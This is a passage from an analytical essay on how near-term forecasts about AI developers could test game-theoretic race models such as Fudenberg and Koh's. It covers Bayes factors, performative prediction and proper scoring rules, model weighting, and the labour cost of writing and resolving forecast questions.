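Fudenberg and Koh's game does poorly on all three conditions, especially the range. In both its racing and its pacing equilibrium, firms develop at full speed while their capability is below the safety threshold. If a year of forecasts that developers will keep going at full speed all came true, the Bayes factor between the two versions would still be 1. Firms' conduct can distinguish the versions only at the threshold. There is no agreed way to measure where that is, so the modeller would have to register a position for it as another auxiliary assumption.

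Evidence from just above the threshold may also be of little help in predicting the rest of the race. Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 as before, with firms discounting future profits at a rate of 3. Suppose the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive, rises by 8 for each unit of capability above the threshold. If it keeps rising, the number that summarises the danger is about 1.05, above the upper cutoff of 1, so racing forever is not an equilibrium. If the hazard instead levels off 0.05 above the threshold, the number is at most 0.4, below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. Accidents are equally likely in both cases until the hazard levels off, so accident records from before that point can't show which case is real. The firms in the game know the whole hazard curve, so their conduct at the threshold would reveal which case holds. Real developers don't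 know the curve and may change course as they learn more.

Higher stakes can also reverse the model's forecast. Suppose the hazard is 1.2 at any distance above the threshold. With α = 2, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. If profits came to depend more on capability and α rose to 3.5, the cutoffs would move to 1.25 and 1.75, and the firms would race even though the hazard had not changed.

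The decision rule would probably change if governments took over from companies. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model maximise profit, and a disaster matters to them only because it ends those profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took social losses into account, as a government might. They suggest their results may apply to competition between the United States and China, but a good score on forecasts about companies would be weak evidence that the results carry over.

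The model has exactly two firms, so in its number of competitors it would fit a later stage with two survivors better than it fits the present. Its defenders could use this to excuse a poor score, so they should say in advance whether they think today's developers fit the model well enough to test it.

### Experiments and long-range forecasts

When the rules and payoffs stay fixed, early behavior seems to carry over. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants who chose unsafe development in the first round were more likely to choose it later, though the effect was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. But those races lasted about nine rounds, with the same two players throughout. Results for one number of competitors may not hold for another, since in *Humans Are More Diverse* the effect of being ahead or behind varied unevenly with the number of players.

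Long-term evidence from real politics is rare. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

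This suggests that skill lasts longer on topics where expertise already helps in the short run. However, the study had only two topics and 47 forecasters, and all the successes on nuclear weapons came from three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The later stage of an AI race may well depend on a single event of that size, and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views on such risks.

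### Why failure can count for more than success

A race model's account of the later stage usually depends on its account of how competitors choose now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is right about how competitors choose now and, if it is, a 30% chance that they will still choose that way later. The model then has a 15% chance of being right about both. Good near-term scores might raise the 50% to 90%, and so the 15% to 27%, but they can't raise the chance of being right about both above 30%. Poor scores could lower the 50% to 10%, and so the 15% to 3%, and still worse scores could bring the chance of being right about both close to zero.

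If a model's near-term forecasts fail, a defender can reply that developers will start to behave as the model describes once the stakes rise. That could be true, but it is a new claim that the model's account of today's developers no longer supports. A failed forecast is also limited evidence against the model, because the fault may lie in an auxiliary assumption (the Duhem problem).

### When developers read their own forecasts

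Developers can read forecasts about themselves. A company that sees a 70% forecast that it will drop a safety clause may keep the clause to avoid embarrassment, or drop it sooner because people expect it to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

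They analyse the problem with a biased coin, which is easy to adapt to a race question. Suppose a developer has a 70% chance of loosening a clause if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of 50% has no effect, but each ten points above 50% adds two points to the chance. If a modeller publishes 70%, the true chance becomes 74%. If the modeller then publishes 74%, it becomes 74.8%. Only a forecast of 75% matches the chance it produces.

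In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, µ = 0.2 is the coin's own bias and ε = 0.2 is the strength of the reaction to the forecast. The accurate published forecast is ½ + µ/(1 − ε), and the forecast with the best expected Brier score is ½ + µ/(1 − 2ε). A negative ε describes a developer that tries to prove the forecast wrong.

| Reaction to the forecast | Accurate if sealed | Accurate if published | Best Brier score if published |
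|---|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 0) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fulfils it (ε = 0.2) | 70% | 75% | 83% |
| Resists it (ε = −0.2) | 70% | 67% | 64% |

In the second row, publishing 83% raises the true chance to about 77%. The forecast is six or seven points too high, but its expected Brier score is 0.183, which is better than the accurate forecast's 0.188. This is because the exaggeration makes the event more certain, and more certain events are easier to score well on.

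The usual proof that a scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that forecasters can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasters can influence the event, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, under fairly mild conditions. Errors of more than 5–10% were common in its simulations. For yes-or-no questions, it is possible to design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that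 proper rules can reward manipulation and proposes a simple class of rules that avoids it.

Registering the code gives some protection, because a modeller can't later exaggerate probabilities that come from a frozen program. The modeller could still choose priors that lead to an exaggerated forecast.

When a forecast influences the event it predicts, several different forecasts can each prove accurate. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers react. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate. A race could work similarly at intermediate levels of danger, where the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may either race or pace. A widely trusted forecast of racing might convince each firm that its rival will race, and the model that produced it would then score well partly because the forecast influenced the firms. Hardt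 and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) review, *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning about the world from steering it, and a high score alone doesn't show which has happened.

There may also be no accurate forecast to publish. If a developer is 90% likely to loosen a clause when the published forecast is 50% or less, and 10% likely when it is higher, every published forecast will be wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues note that at least one accurate forecast always exists if the developer's probability of loosening the clause changes continuously with the forecast.

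Sealing the forecast until the question resolves avoids these problems, and 70% is then the right answer in the example. But nobody can use a sealed forecast to prepare for the event or prevent it. If a published warning persuades a developer to keep a safety clause, the model gets a bad score for a useful forecast. Sealing also doesn't fully hide the forecast if the model's code is public, because a developer can run it. Sealing the questions too would hide what the judge is watching, but then a public platform couldn't supply a baseline.

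A compromise is to publish each forecast once the developer can no longer change the outcome, even if the judge has yet to rule. Another is to register two probabilities, one if the forecast is sealed and one if it is published, and score whichever applies. A modeller could seal a random half of the forecasts to measure the effect of publication, but detecting a shift from 70% to 74% with 80% probability would take about 2,000 independent questions in each half.

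The effect is probably small for most race models, since few executives are likely to read them. It would matter more for a forecast that a government commissioned about a named company, or for a prominent market in which the company's own employees could trade.

### What a weak test can still do

The test is weak because it has few independent outcomes and their bearing on the later stage is uncertain. Even so, trying to derive the probabilities can expose models that yield no checkable predictions, and this requires no outcomes. If a modeller can't say what would be less likely under the model than under its rivals, the record can't support the model's advice about the later stage. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns that vague forecasts can be impossible to judge afterwards.

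A weak test can also rule out extreme models. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that a trailing developer will loosen a commitment in each of three independent periods, and none does. That outcome is 1,000 times as probable under a baseline forecast of 50% for each period. It would take hundreds of questions to distinguish a model that forecasts 55% from one that forecasts 45%, but a model that is confidently wrong can fail within a year or two.

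The third use is to set weights when several models inform one decision. Suppose a government wants to know how likely developers are to race through the later stage. A racing model implies 90%, a pacing model implies 20%, and the government's own estimate without them is 50%. It thinks there is a 30% chance that one of the two models will still apply in the later stage. If both models get equal weight, the combined estimate is 51.5%. If near-term results favour the racing model by a Bayes factor of 6, the estimate rises to 59%. No near-term result could move it outside the range from 41% to 62%, so the test could not affect a decision that would change only at, say, 80%.

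Climate scientists face a similar problem when they weight models by how well they reproduce past observations and then use those weights for future projections. *Physics-guided probabilistic modeling of extreme precipitation under climate change* (2017) notes that models with better records often make the same projections as models with worse ones. Weighting race models by their near-term accuracy is likewise worthwhile only if they disagree about the stage of the race we want to forecast.

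Covid-19 forecasters had an advantage over both groups, because they could observe outcomes at every forecast length they cared about. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) could therefore test separate weights for each length. Even so, in *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which combined computer models with human judgement, weighting by past performance improved some forecasts of deaths and worsened others, compared with equal weights. Race modellers will have far less data, so they should start with equal weights and move away from them slowly.

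### The cost of the questions

Resolving the questions takes the least work. Bosse and colleagues found that careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. For 36 questions and two judges, that is about 16 hours a year.

The estimates for the remaining work are rough guesses. If writing and checking a question takes four hours, and deriving probabilities from four models takes an hour per model, 36 questions need 288 hours. Archiving documents and checking sources for 15 minutes a month per question adds 54 hours over six months. The total is about 340 hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work. Linking each model to observable events probably takes another few weeks per model.

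Language models could draft many of the questions, but using them as judges would save little and add risk. One of Bosse and colleagues' models tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. That is a serious weakness for questions about training pauses, because headlines have overstated what a company did.

Modellers can save much more by asking fewer questions. In the earlier example of 36 independent questions, dropping the 30 on which the models differed by only 10 points would cut the annual cost by about five sixths but lose less than a quarter of the expected evidence.
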